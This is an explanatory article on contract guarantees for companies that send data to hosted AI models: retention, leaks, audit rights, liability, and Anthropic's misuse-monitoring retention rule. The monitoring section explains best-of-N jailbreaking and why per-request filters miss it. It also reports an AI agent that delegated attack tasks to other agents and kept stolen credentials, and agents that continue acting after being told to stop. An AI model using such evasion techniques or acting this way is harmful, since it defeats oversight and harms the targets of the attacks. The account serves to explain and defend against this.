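# Data guarantees for companies that use hosted AI models: audit rights, data discovery and damages for leaks

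## How a company's data travels through a hosted model

A hosted AI model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and customers reach it over a network. Companies use these models to summarise contracts, write code and search their own records, which means sending the material to a provider, the company that runs the model and receives the data. In return, they ask for data guarantees. These include limits on what the provider may do with the material, rights to audit the provider, duties to find and delete the data it holds, and damages if the data leaks. Here, a leak is any disclosure or use that the contract does not permit, so a provider that trains a model on a customer's files without permission has leaked them, even if no outsider sees them.

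Companies worried about sending their secrets to AI services even before chatbots. According to the technology lawyer Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, IBM restricted its employees' use of Apple's Siri in 2012 because Siri might send company secrets to a firm that would use them to improve its service. The worry became general in spring 2023, when engineers at Samsung pasted source code and meeting notes into ChatGPT. Samsung barred such tools from its devices within weeks; several large banks had already restricted them. By then OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had changed its terms for software developers. Under its *API data usage policies*, from March 1, 2023 it stopped training on data sent through its API (the connection that lets one program call another) unless the customer chose to share it. In August it launched ChatGPT Enterprise with the same promise, and it has since become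 normal for providers not to train on business customers' data by default.

A hypothetical insurer pays a provider $2 million a year and sends it 400,000 claim files, so the annual fee comes to $5 per file. Each file holds a claimant's name and bank details, often medical reports, and staff notes on whether the claim is honest and what it will cost. The files therefore contain other people's confidential medical information as well as the insurer's own confidential judgments.

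### One request, step by step

A claims handler who wants a summary of one file might paste it into the provider's chat product. An insurer with 400,000 files more likely has its own software, which combines the file with instructions and the relevant policy wording and sends them through the API. Copies can accumulate on the company's systems before any data is sent to the provider. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, keeps plain-text transcripts of its sessions on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's documentation.

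The request then goes either straight to the model's developer or through a cloud company that resells the model. This decides who the "data processor" is, a term from European privacy law for a company that handles personal data on another's behalf. For Anthropic's Claude models, Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives the following division:

| Where the customer buys Claude | Who processes the data |
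| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, version that Anthropic manages | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud, version that Google manages | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon Web Services (AWS) |

The company that bills for a model may not be the one that operates it. Microsoft bills for Claude in Foundry, its catalogue of AI models, but Anthropic operates the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's safety team, so some of it can leave Microsoft's cloud even when the customer has chosen to run Claude there. InfoQ quoted a Reddit user who said a client, a large Dutch bank, forbids Claude through Foundry because of this set-up. This is one anonymous post, but the objection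 is understandable. By contrast, Microsoft itself hosts OpenAI's models on the same service and promises that OpenAI cannot see the prompts.

The request travels in encrypted form. For its American and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses a service from Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests inside the chosen region. So the first machine to handle the claim file in readable form may belong to a subprocessor, a company that handles data on the provider's behalf. The file then goes to the inference servers, which run the model. OpenAI's list of subprocessors, last updated in July 2026, names Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as suppliers of that infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Where are your servers located?*, Anthropic also uses several clouds and by default may route business traffic to the United States, Europe, Asia or Australia.

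On the server, the model computes its reply piece by piece. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change as it does this, and the model retains nothing of the file once the reply is finished. To train on the file, the provider has to save a copy and use it in a later training run, which is why so much of the bargaining is about storage.

Providers store some data briefly, only to save money. Long prompts are expensive to process, and much of their text, such as the insurer's standing instructions, repeats from one request to the next, so providers cache the model's intermediate calculations for reuse. A cached token, or fragment of text, costs roughly a tenth as much as a fresh one, according to tianpan.co's *Prompt Caching's Hidden Tax* (2026), an engineer's blog post. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company holds the calculations in memory for five minutes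 or an hour, together with hashes (short fingerprints of the text). OpenAI may keep encrypted calculations on the machines that run the model for up to 24 hours.

Logs last longer. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain both prompt and reply, for up to 30 days. Anthropic generally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but its *How long do you store my organization's data?* lists exceptions. If Anthropic's classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) flag a conversation as a violation of its usage policy, it may keep the text for two years and the classifiers' scores for seven. If an employee clicks the thumbs-up button, Anthropic keeps a record for five years. Some customers obtain zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store inputs and outputs after answering, subject to listed exceptions.

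Microsoft gives the fullest account of what happens to text that looks suspicious. Filters check each prompt and reply as it passes through the service. A separate system looks for recurring signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's traffic, which an AI model reviews by default. If human review is needed, an authorised Microsoft employee retrieves individual items by their request number, using a locked-down workstation and with a manager's approval. When a customer deploys a model in the European Economic Area, the employees who do this also work there.

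OpenAI may pass samples of flagged content to outside moderators at TaskUs and Accenture, some of them in the Philippines. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS does the checking on Bedrock and keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what classifiers flag.

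An honest insurer's data could still reach a reviewer, because an injury claim that describes an assault might well trip a filter meant for violent content. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against account bans and reversed 42,000 of them, about 11 percent. These figures cover bans on whole accounts, so they give only a rough idea of how often a classifier misjudges a single file.

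### Features that keep data on purpose

Many features work only if the provider stores data, and large customers often want these features. The obvious way to process 400,000 files is as a batch, a queue of jobs that the provider works through in its own time. Anthropic keeps batches for 29 days, even for a customer with zero data retention (ZDR). When Claude runs code in a container, Anthropic keeps data from the container for up to 30 days. OpenAI keeps files that a customer uploads for repeated use until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set.

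Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a customer's own examples, which here might be thousands of past claims and the decisions staff made on them. OpenAI keeps fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it. Microsoft reserves the fine-tuned model for the customer who supplied the data, and that customer can delete the model.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, can also store data in memory. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes how an agent on the company's managed service can write notes to a store that outlasts the session and holds up to 2,000 documents. Every change creates a new version and leaves the earlier one in an audit trail, so if the agent edits out a claimant's name, the name can remain in the history unless the customer redacts it there too. When Claude works in Slack, the office chat service, Anthropic keeps a second copy of the conversation,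 and deleting a Slack message does not remove it from that copy. Agents also call outside tools, and once OpenAI's service sends data to another company's tool server, that company's retention policy applies.

### Five kinds of leak

Training on customer data is what companies feared in 2023, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them for a stranger. *Contracting for AI Model Training*, by the law firm Venable, warns that a contract may allow training without using the word, since permission to process customer data to "improve" or "enhance" the service can be enough. Venable, which advises both sides of such deals, adds that training a private copy of the model for one customer typically avoids the risk, often at a higher price. If the insurer has signed an "improve" clause like this, training on its files does not count as a leak under the contract, even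 if its managers believed they had agreed to something else.

The clearest recent evidence is for theft of stored records. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. In the first, criminals took billing details and credentials. In the second, they broke into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research machines, moved from there to Fireworks's development machines, and reached customers' datasets. Fireworks notified customers of the second breach on November 9, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

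The Fireworks hack exposed data belonging to its customers' own customers and workers. Notion, which makes workplace software and used Fireworks as a supplier, told its customers that the attackers had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of its workspaces (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*). Uber lost drivers' personal information through the same provider. A secondary account, Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*, reports at least 7,870 people affected in three states. None of those drivers had chosen Fireworks, and few are likely to have heard of it. Hackers also target subprocessors of the largest developers. WorkOS, which manages logins for business versions of ChatGPT when customers opt for it, disclosed a hack that autumn (Arghire, 2026, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose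 Hacks*). A breach at a subprocessor does not by itself mean that the hackers obtained data from OpenAI's customers.

A company's data can be exposed to another customer without anyone stealing it. According to the blog post on caching, the risk depends on where a developer marks the end of the reusable part of a prompt, because the system treats everything above that mark as interchangeable between requests. If one claimant's details are above the mark, they may appear in an answer about someone else, with no error message. The post is an engineer's warning about a mechanism and does not establish how often such leaks occur.

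A court or government agency can also compel a provider to hand over data it holds. Anthropic reserves the right to retain data where the law requires it, even under ZDR, and a court can order a provider to preserve records it would otherwise have deleted. Confidentiality clauses usually permit disclosure that the law requires, but the provider breaches them if it hands over more than the order covers or fails to give the customer a warning it had promised. The practical harm to the insurer may be the same whether or not the disclosure is a breach.

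The remaining kind is the use of derived material, which is the hardest to define. Contracts usually protect "customer content", meaning inputs and outputs, but often don't cover metadata, the records of who used what and when. OpenAI classes usage statistics and the templates that customers write for structured answers as "system data", which its promises about storage region do not cover. Google Cloud likewise excludes the hashes it keeps for caching from the added protections for "Customer Data". Under ZDR, Anthropic still retains the results of its misuse classifiers.

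Know-how is a more valuable derivative. Brown imagines a manufacturer whose supplier strips every name and serial number from twenty years of failure records, then uses the records to improve a shared AI system. A rival never sees the records but gets a tool that has learned which combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a breakdown. Brown calls this a "knowledge leak", and deleting the source files afterwards does not undo it. The insurer's equivalent would be its ability to recognise fraudulent claims, which removing claimants' names from the files would not protect. Brown's example is hypothetical, and Brown does not document a case in which a competitor gained this way.

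### The contract, and whose contract it is

A business customer's agreement usually has four parts. The services agreement contains the main terms, including confidentiality, ownership and liability. The data processing addendum sets out what the provider may do with personal data, which subprocessors it may use and how soon it must report a breach. The usage policy binds the customer, and the provider enforces it through misuse checks. The order form records products, volumes, price and often any special terms the customer has negotiated.

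Much of the practical detail appears only in web documentation, which the provider can rewrite. In June 2026 AWS's documentation described a setting, compulsory for certain models, that allowed Bedrock to share customers' data with the models' developers. By October, according to AWS's *Data retention*, that setting was obsolete and AWS did the reviewing itself. This change favoured customers, but the next might not, which is a reason to put the important points in the signed documents.

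Standard consumer terms leave developers considerable freedom to reuse what people type, according to an article by two lawyers at the firm Goodwin that IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, published about two years after ChatGPT's launch. They write that business terms are more protective and that only the largest customers negotiate their own. Anthropic keeps Claude Code data for five years if a consumer allows training and 30 days if not; for businesses, 30 days is standard. If a claims handler pastes a file into a personal account, the consumer terms of that account apply, and the insurer has no contract to enforce. The insurer is left with the clean-up steps in *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026), which are to verify the exposure, preserve evidence, contain the damage and work out whether the law requires notice to anyone.

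When a provider breaks a business contract, what it owes depends first on how lawyers classify the loss. Direct loss is what would ordinarily follow from such a breach, such as the extra cost of hiring another firm to finish processing the files. Consequential loss arises from the injured party's particular circumstances, such as a merger that collapses on the news. The distinction goes back to *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854, in which a carrier was slow to deliver a mill's broken crankshaft. The court refused the millers their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill stood idle without the shaft. The cost of notifying 400,000 claimants could be either kind of loss unless the contract settles the point. The classification matters because vendors typically open negotiations by capping or disclaiming consequential loss while leaving the customer's own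 liability unlimited, the Goodwin lawyers write.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a stated event, usually a claim by a third party. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all indemnify paying customers against intellectual property claims, but the conditions can include following the product instructions exactly, and customers may have to indemnify the vendor in turn. If claimants sue the insurer because the provider leaked their medical reports, an indemnity limited to intellectual property won't cover the loss, so the insurer needs one that names data breaches.

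## The providers' case: published promises, outside certificates and standard terms

Most business customers get the same package from a provider: a published promise not to train on their data, an outside auditor's report on its security, and a standard contract that limits what it will pay if something goes wrong. This package suits providers because it keeps down their costs and liability, but there is a good case that it suits most customers too.

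Checking a provider is expensive, and customers who share the same servers mostly need the same things checked. An assurance report lets them share the cost. An outside auditor examines the provider's controls, often under a framework called SOC 2, and the provider shows the report to customers who ask for it. If each of Fireworks AI's 10,000 or more customers inspected it once a year, about 40 inspections would start every working day, taking time from the engineers who secure its systems. Small customers gain most, because few of them could pay for their own inspection.

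An inspection can also cause a leak. According to Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*, the company keeps customers' data "logically separated", meaning that access controls keep it apart but customers may share hardware. An inspector searching the logs for the insurer's claim files might come across a bank's loan applications. This is a good reason to restrict what an inspector may see but a weaker reason to refuse inspections, since a provider could show customers only their own records or let one independent auditor inspect on behalf of many.

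All of a provider's business customers rely on the same promise, so a single proven breach would give every one of them a reason to leave. Dinneen and Vagle (2026), two Stanford law students, warn in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* that AI companies may use what they learn from customers to compete with them. Even they accept that a company caught doing this would risk "substantial reputational harm", and they report that suspicion alone has brought rebukes from across corporate America. But they doubt that reputation is enough. It deters a provider only if somebody can discover the breach and customers can get an equally good model elsewhere.

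Limited liability also keeps prices down. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* describes its liability limits as "an essential basis of the bargain". Suppose a provider agreed to pay the insurer $100 for every leaked file. A breach that exposed all 400,000 files would cost the provider $40 million, or 20 years of the insurer's fees. If the chance of such a breach were even 1 percent a year, the provider would have to add $400,000 to the insurer's $2 million annual bill to cover the expected loss. It would probably add more, because one break-in can expose many customers at once, and simultaneous losses are harder to insure than losses spread over time.

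Customers can sometimes pay more for a higher liability cap, which the Goodwin lawyers writing for IAPP say comes with higher-priced enterprise contracts. The price argument therefore justifies a low default cap, but not a refusal to sell a higher one.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic put in writing

OpenAI's current services agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that sells alerts about changes to companies' terms. The agreement's training clause has the same wording as in the May 2025 version, which is the source for the table's entries on yearly audit reports and changes to terms.

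| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training promise | Will not use customer content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees | "May not train models" on customer content, unless the customer switches on a setting that allows it |
| Customer content | "The Input and the Output" | "Submissions" by the customer and its users, and "responses generated" to them |
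| Default retention for the API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Generally up to 30 days |
| Who can get ZDR | API customers that OpenAI approves | Customers that Anthropic approves |
| What ZDR leaves out | Stored conversations, uploaded files, fine-tuning and batches; images flagged as possible child abuse; models that OpenAI withdraws from ZDR for a particular customer | Batches; results of misuse classifiers; any model that Anthropic designates as "covered" |
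| Audit | Copy of audit reports once a year; inspection once a year at the customer's expense, where privacy law requires it | Audit reports on request; audit once a year at the customer's expense, or sooner on signs of non-compliance |
| Changes to terms | At least 30 days' notice of material changes; order forms already signed keep the old terms | Take effect 30 days after posting; not retroactive |

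A customer with ZDR may unknowingly let OpenAI store its data, because OpenAI leaves on the features that ZDR does not cover and only warns that they may store data. An engineer who submits the insurer's 400,000 files as a batch could leave them on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes them, while managers believe that OpenAI is keeping nothing. OpenAI offers approved customers a looser alternative called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps nearly all prompts and replies out of the abuse logs but lets the customer use every feature. Under either arrangement, the customer takes on responsibility for ensuring that its own users follow OpenAI's policies.

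Both companies also reserve the right to withdraw ZDR. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives OpenAI's eligible API customers "a clear promise" that the company does not keep their prompts or replies. Under OpenAI's developer documentation, however, the company can withdraw a model from ZDR for a particular customer, with advance written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

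Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* give it a broader power. It can designate a model as covered and then retain and review whatever customers send to it, even if they have ZDR. An earlier version of the terms had no such clause. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for two of its strongest models, which offers some support to both sides of the argument. Dinneen and Vagle cite the rule as a sign that a provider with a model nobody can match can tighten its terms, but OpenAI was soon advertising the opposite policy, and Anthropic has since begun to soften the rule.

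A company that buys through a cloud service has a different contract. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* says that when customers use Claude through another company's platform, that platform's terms govern. Anthropic says its technology gives it no access to what customers send or receive on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, except for covered models. AWS does its own reviewing on Bedrock, so the exception may matter there only if that arrangement changes.

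Microsoft's promise for OpenAI's models on Azure, its cloud service, lists more kinds of data than either developer's training clause. The version IAPP quoted about two years after ChatGPT's launch covers prompts, replies, embeddings (numerical representations of text) and any training data the customer supplies. Microsoft promises not to use any of these to improve OpenAI's models or to train the foundation models in its own service.

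OpenAI and Anthropic can both change their standard terms, but a customer who has signed an order form with OpenAI is much better protected than one who clicked "I agree". Under OpenAI's May 2025 terms, later changes do not affect a signed order form unless they concern a new feature, and the order form prevails if it conflicts with OpenAI's other documents. Customers without an order form accept changes by continuing to use the service.

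Past changes to the terms have both helped and hurt customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) ruled out training on content only if it came from "paid Services", and the current promise has no such limit. But the 2024 terms also required Anthropic to tell a customer promptly if it suspected a breach of the customer's confidential information, and the current confidentiality clause does not. The data addendum does require Anthropic to report a security breach within 48 hours of becoming aware of it, but only if the breach affects personal data. The deadline would therefore apply if hackers took the insurer's claim files, but not if they took only its internal rules for spotting fraud.

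The audit clauses give customers more audit rights than the argument for shared reports would suggest. Anthropic's business customers automatically accept its data addendum with the main terms, and the addendum lets them audit the company with their own staff or an outside firm once both sides agree on the scope. The customer usually pays Anthropic's costs as well as its own, unless the law requires the audit or a security breach prompted it. In its addendum, OpenAI (2025) allows inspections only as far as privacy law requires, and it can offer a summary of its audit reports instead where the law permits.

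These audit rights are limited mainly because they appear in documents about personal data. OpenAI's addendum covers only personal data. Anthropic's lets customers check its "applicable controls" and its compliance with the addendum, but the promise not to train is in the main terms. The insurer could probably use either clause to ask what happened to claimants' records. It would have more trouble using them to find out whether a model had learned the insurer's methods for pricing a claim, which a competitor would want to know.

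### Uses that the promises may not cover

Dinneen and Vagle mainly complain that the promises are vague. OpenAI defines input as what customers "input to the Services", which is circular, and neither company explains what it means to "train" a model or to "develop or improve" a service. They think the promises probably cover training a model on customers' prompts, whether by current methods or new ones, but they are less sure about other uses. A provider might turn the insurer's claim files into an evaluation set, which is a set of questions for testing models. It might also use the files to adjust a model's standing instructions, to decide which model should handle which request, or to train a separate classifier that looks for misuse. These uses could improve the provider's business without changing the model that the insurer uses.

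They recommend that contracts list what a provider may do with customers' data and forbid everything else. OpenAI's agreement already does this for customer content, in the sentence before the one they quote. It lets OpenAI use the content only as necessary to provide the service to the customer, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Using the content in an evaluation set for future models does not fit easily into any of those purposes.

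It is harder to tell whether the agreement lets OpenAI train a misuse classifier on customers' prompts, because OpenAI and a customer could each cite a sentence in support of their reading. Doing so would help to "prevent abuse", a purpose that was missing from the list in OpenAI's older *Business Terms*. But it would also improve the service, which the next sentence of the agreement forbids without the customer's consent.

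Anthropic's promise looks narrower because it bans only training. But Anthropic also treats customer content as confidential information, which it may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. It has no duty to the insurer to write test questions based on the insurer's claims, and it would struggle to show that it has a right to. For personal data, the addendum limits Anthropic to providing and maintaining the service, which includes debugging only to fix errors that affect "existing intended functionality". These two clauses, which Dinneen and Vagle don't discuss, together close much of the gap they describe.

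A customer could make these arguments, but an arbitrator might reject them. Both companies send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so a ruling on what "train" means might never become public.

The critics have a stronger argument about material that a provider derives from customer content. Anthropic has published methods for sorting de-identified conversations into categories of use, and Dinneen and Vagle say it does this at least for safety monitoring. If such a system reported that insurers were increasingly using Claude to detect staged car accidents, that sentence would not be customer content on a literal reading, because no customer submitted it or received it as a response. Anthropic's clause on covered models supports this reading, since it lists inputs, outputs and "other data regarding Customer's use" as if the last were something separate.

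Providers answer that metadata does not contain what customers wrote. OpenAI defines "system data" as account data, metadata and usage data that "do not contain Customer Content", and says it uses them to manage and operate its services. Under that definition, a usage report that quoted a claim file would still be customer content. However, in the same documentation OpenAI describes its classifiers' results as "metadata derived from that customer content", and its description of ZDR mentions only removing customer content from the abuse logs. Classifier labels on 400,000 files could reveal which kinds of claim the insurer handles and how the mix is changing, even though a single label reveals little.

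Rules on de-identified data do not solve this problem. Where American privacy law applies and a customer allows de-identified processing, OpenAI commits not to try to identify the people concerned. This protects the claimants but not the insurer, whose business methods are just as useful to a competitor with the names removed.

Dinneen and Vagle would extend the definition of customer content to everything a provider infers or synthesises from a company's use of AI, including summaries the company never sees. They would still let providers do necessary things such as counting tokens. This would be an improvement for the customer, and a provider that does not exploit derived data would lose little by agreeing to it. But few customers are likely to know whether others have already won such a clause. According to Dinneen and Vagle, AI companies have offered better data protection when customers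 learned what others had negotiated, which suggests the standard terms are not the best available.

Some exceptions are clear. Both companies may use feedback freely, so if a claims handler explains in a comment box why a summary was wrong, the provider could treat the explanation as feedback and use it. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which take priority over the main agreement, add that OpenAI is not responsible for data once a customer's chosen app has passed it to another company. OpenAI also gives no assurance that content will be secure in features still being tested.

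### The dispute over reasoning text

Many current models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often hide this reasoning from the customer. In *Alex Karp was right*, a commentary in Fortune, Fish (2026) argues that the contracts do not settle who owns it. It is not input, because the customer did not send it, and it may not be output if the provider never returns it. Fish compares the model to a consultant who takes a client's confidential forecast, fills a notebook with calculations, hands over a one-sentence answer and keeps the notebook. Anthropic bills customers for this hidden reasoning and returns the raw text only in encrypted form, which Fish says only Anthropic can decode.

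The classification matters because both the promise not to train and the customer's ownership rights depend on it. Fish adds that ZDR is no solution, partly because customers need separate approval to get it. Fish runs Ditto, whose software keeps applications working without a cloud connection. Fish therefore gains if businesses lose trust in cloud services, but the gap in the wording is real.

It probably matters less than Fish suggests. Reasoning about a claim is sensitive mainly because it repeats facts from the claim file, and those facts are still the insurer's input when the model copies them. A provider that trained on the reasoning would therefore be using the file. OpenAI's promise not to "use" customer content to improve its services seems broad enough to forbid that. Anthropic's ban on training "on" customer content is easier to read narrowly, although its confidentiality clause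 would still protect what the insurer had disclosed. Reasoning that contains only a method, such as a general way of recognising inflated repair bills, is a harder case. If the model worked out the method itself, the insurer's right to it is unclear.

Fish points to how closely AI companies guard reasoning text as evidence that it is valuable. OpenAI cited competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the reasoning of o1, an early reasoning model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to help train competing models. This shows that a model's text is valuable to a rival that lacks the model. But it is weak evidence that Anthropic wants the insurer's reasoning text, because Anthropic can generate as much of Claude's reasoning as it likes from its own prompts.

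Providers could settle the matter by adding one sentence that defines "output" to include any text the model produces while working on a request, whether or not the customer sees it.

### The incident record

The known incidents mostly involve suppliers and software faults. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, its web analytics supplier. The stolen records included names, email addresses and approximate locations of people with API accounts. They contained no prompts, replies or other customer content as the contract defines it, and were closer to OpenAI's "system data". An attacker could still use them to send convincing fake emails to the people who manage companies' OpenAI accounts.

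In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, caused it to summarise emails that users had marked as confidential. A setting that customers relied on had failed, and a promise not to train on the emails would not have prevented this.

The Fireworks hack that autumn was more serious, because the hackers reached customers' own data. Notion, one of the customers affected, might have learned something about its supplier's security from Fireworks's latest assurance report, but the report could not have shown how the hackers would get in.

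None of these cases involved training, and nobody has publicly shown that a provider trained on business customers' data in breach of its terms. Dinneen and Vagle have every reason to cite an example, but they give none and write that it is unclear whether AI companies do this at all. The lack of examples is some evidence against such training, since OpenAI has made its promise to API customers since March 2023 and a large secret programme would depend on many employees keeping quiet.

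The providers' clean record is much better evidence about theft than about training, because outsiders are less likely to notice training. A theft often comes to light because the law requires the company to report it or because the thieves try to sell what they took. When a provider trains on a customer's file, the customer still has the file and the service works as before. Dinneen and Vagle conclude that, without whistleblowers or a legal duty of disclosure, customers would have to infer a breach from the outside.

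## The dispute over whether providers must keep some data to catch misuse

Providers also have to detect misuse by people who use AI models to commit fraud or attack computer systems. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that it could not detect such misuse of its most capable models without records. It began storing prompts and replies for 30 days, and customers who wanted nothing stored could not use those models.

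Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only when someone looks at many requests together. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. If each version had an independent 1 percent chance of success, 300 versions would give the attacker about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A filter that checks requests one at a time would not detect the repetition.

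This example is weaker than it looks, because even under ZDR Anthropic keeps the results of its misuse classifiers and could notice an account with 299 blocked requests without storing their text. The case for keeping text is stronger when each request looks innocent. A hacker might ask in one session how a login system works and in another for a script that tests passwords, and many programmers ask for both. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

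Anthropic approves each ZDR agreement, so few criminals are likely to hold one. The more likely danger is that someone misuses an honest customer's access. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials taken from business customers. If a thief copied the insurer's API key and used it to write malicious software, the insurer might learn of it only from the bill. Monitoring would therefore protect the insurer as well as the thief's targets.

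OpenAI agrees that some serious risks may appear only across several interactions, for instance when an agent continues to act after its user has told it to stop. But nobody outside the companies can tell how much the stored records improve safety. Anthropic cites cases in its announcement and help pages, but it doesn't say there how many attacks it found through stored records after single-request checks had missed them.

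### The June rule

The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos is available only to approved partners, while Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Most business customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already kept their data for about 30 days. Customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on before they could use either model. The rule applies wherever Anthropic offers the models, including on the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

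*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the rule as a forced exception to customers' existing ZDR contracts. The article also explains that customers had to switch retention on if they wanted the new models. Anthropic did not start storing the data they were already sending to older models. Whether Anthropic broke any agreement depends on whether that agreement promised ZDR for future models, and the signed contracts are private. The clause on covered models in Anthropic's current service terms would make a breach claim hard to win.

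A customer can still lose ZDR for older models by accident. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, ZDR is unavailable in any workspace (a separate area of a customer's account) where people can use a covered model. If the insurer enabled Fable in the workspace where an older Claude model summarises its claim files, it would lose ZDR for those files too. To keep ZDR for them while using Fable, it would need a second workspace or, on Foundry, a second Azure subscription.

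Anthropic has also loosened its wording on when employees may read stored text. In June it said that employees could see a conversation only if its systems flagged "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. A later version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, drops the word "serious" and lists flagging only as an example of when a review can happen. It also omits a statement that reviewers' tools prevent copying and export, but still promises a small group of approved reviewers and a log of every access.

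Flagged text can be kept for longer than the 30 days. CX Today's *Fable 5’s Double Exposure* puts the limit at two years, the same as under Anthropic's general policy.

Customers objected at once. News came out on June 10 that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raised a different worry, that safety monitoring now sat close to "potential government visibility".

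Some customers suspected that Anthropic wanted the data for training. Anthropic denies this, and the rule would have been an expensive way to get training data. In an August risk report, the company acknowledged that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule and that its business could suffer if rivals did not adopt a similar one. OpenAI announced on August 19 that it would not adopt one. The next day, news broke that Anthropic planned to let customers hold the records themselves.

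### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced the new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), at the start of September. It had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest American banks. While they waited for EFS, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with temporary ZDR, which Anthropic later extended to Fable 5.2.

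In late November Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta. This was mostly what it had promised in September, though Bonifacic (2026) called it a softening in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

If the insurer runs Fable under EFS, its prompts and the model's replies are stored in the insurer's own cloud account. The insurer encrypts them with its own keys, decides who may open them and logs each access. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer. Monitoring software then scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or for signs of a stolen password or key.

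If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that the insurer's security team can collect from its storage or feed into its other monitoring systems. The alert contains no prompts or replies, so the team has to look up the conversations in its own records and decide whether it has found a thief, a careless employee or a false alarm. Employees of Anthropic and the cloud company cannot review the conversations, and Anthropic does not train models or classifiers on them.

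Anthropic runs the monitoring software on its own platform. AWS runs it on Bedrock, and Google runs it for the version of Claude that Google manages, so in both cases the data never leaves that company's cloud. Microsoft Foundry was not part of the November beta.

The insurer's keys stop people from reading the files, but the software still has to decrypt them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* emphasizes this difference between what a provider's employees can read and what its systems can read. When the article appeared in August, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how the software would get access, and neither had published an independent audit of its design. The article prefers the simpler privacy rules of the big cloud companies and discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board.

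Anthropic says that alerts go directly to the customer, whose people "take it from there", but it does not say whether it also gets a copy or what evidence it would need to suspend an account. One customer it quotes understands that the logs are not sent anywhere unless the customer agrees. If so, Anthropic would have to ask for proof and could be refused.

Storage in the customer's cloud, customer-held keys and fully automated review are also separate options, and customers have to choose each one they want. If an insurer turns on only the storage, Anthropic's reviewers may still be able to access its data.

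Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data. At 100 kilobytes of text each, the insurer's 400,000 files would total 40 gigabytes, which is cheap to keep. Paying people to investigate alerts will probably cost more.

Anthropic decides who is eligible, and its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that completing the form does not guarantee access. Temporary ZDR covers only a customer's own internal applications unless Anthropic agrees otherwise. This limit makes sense for safety, because a company that passes strangers' prompts to Claude cannot vouch for those strangers. Anthropic may also "modify or withdraw" temporary ZDR, including in response to misuse.

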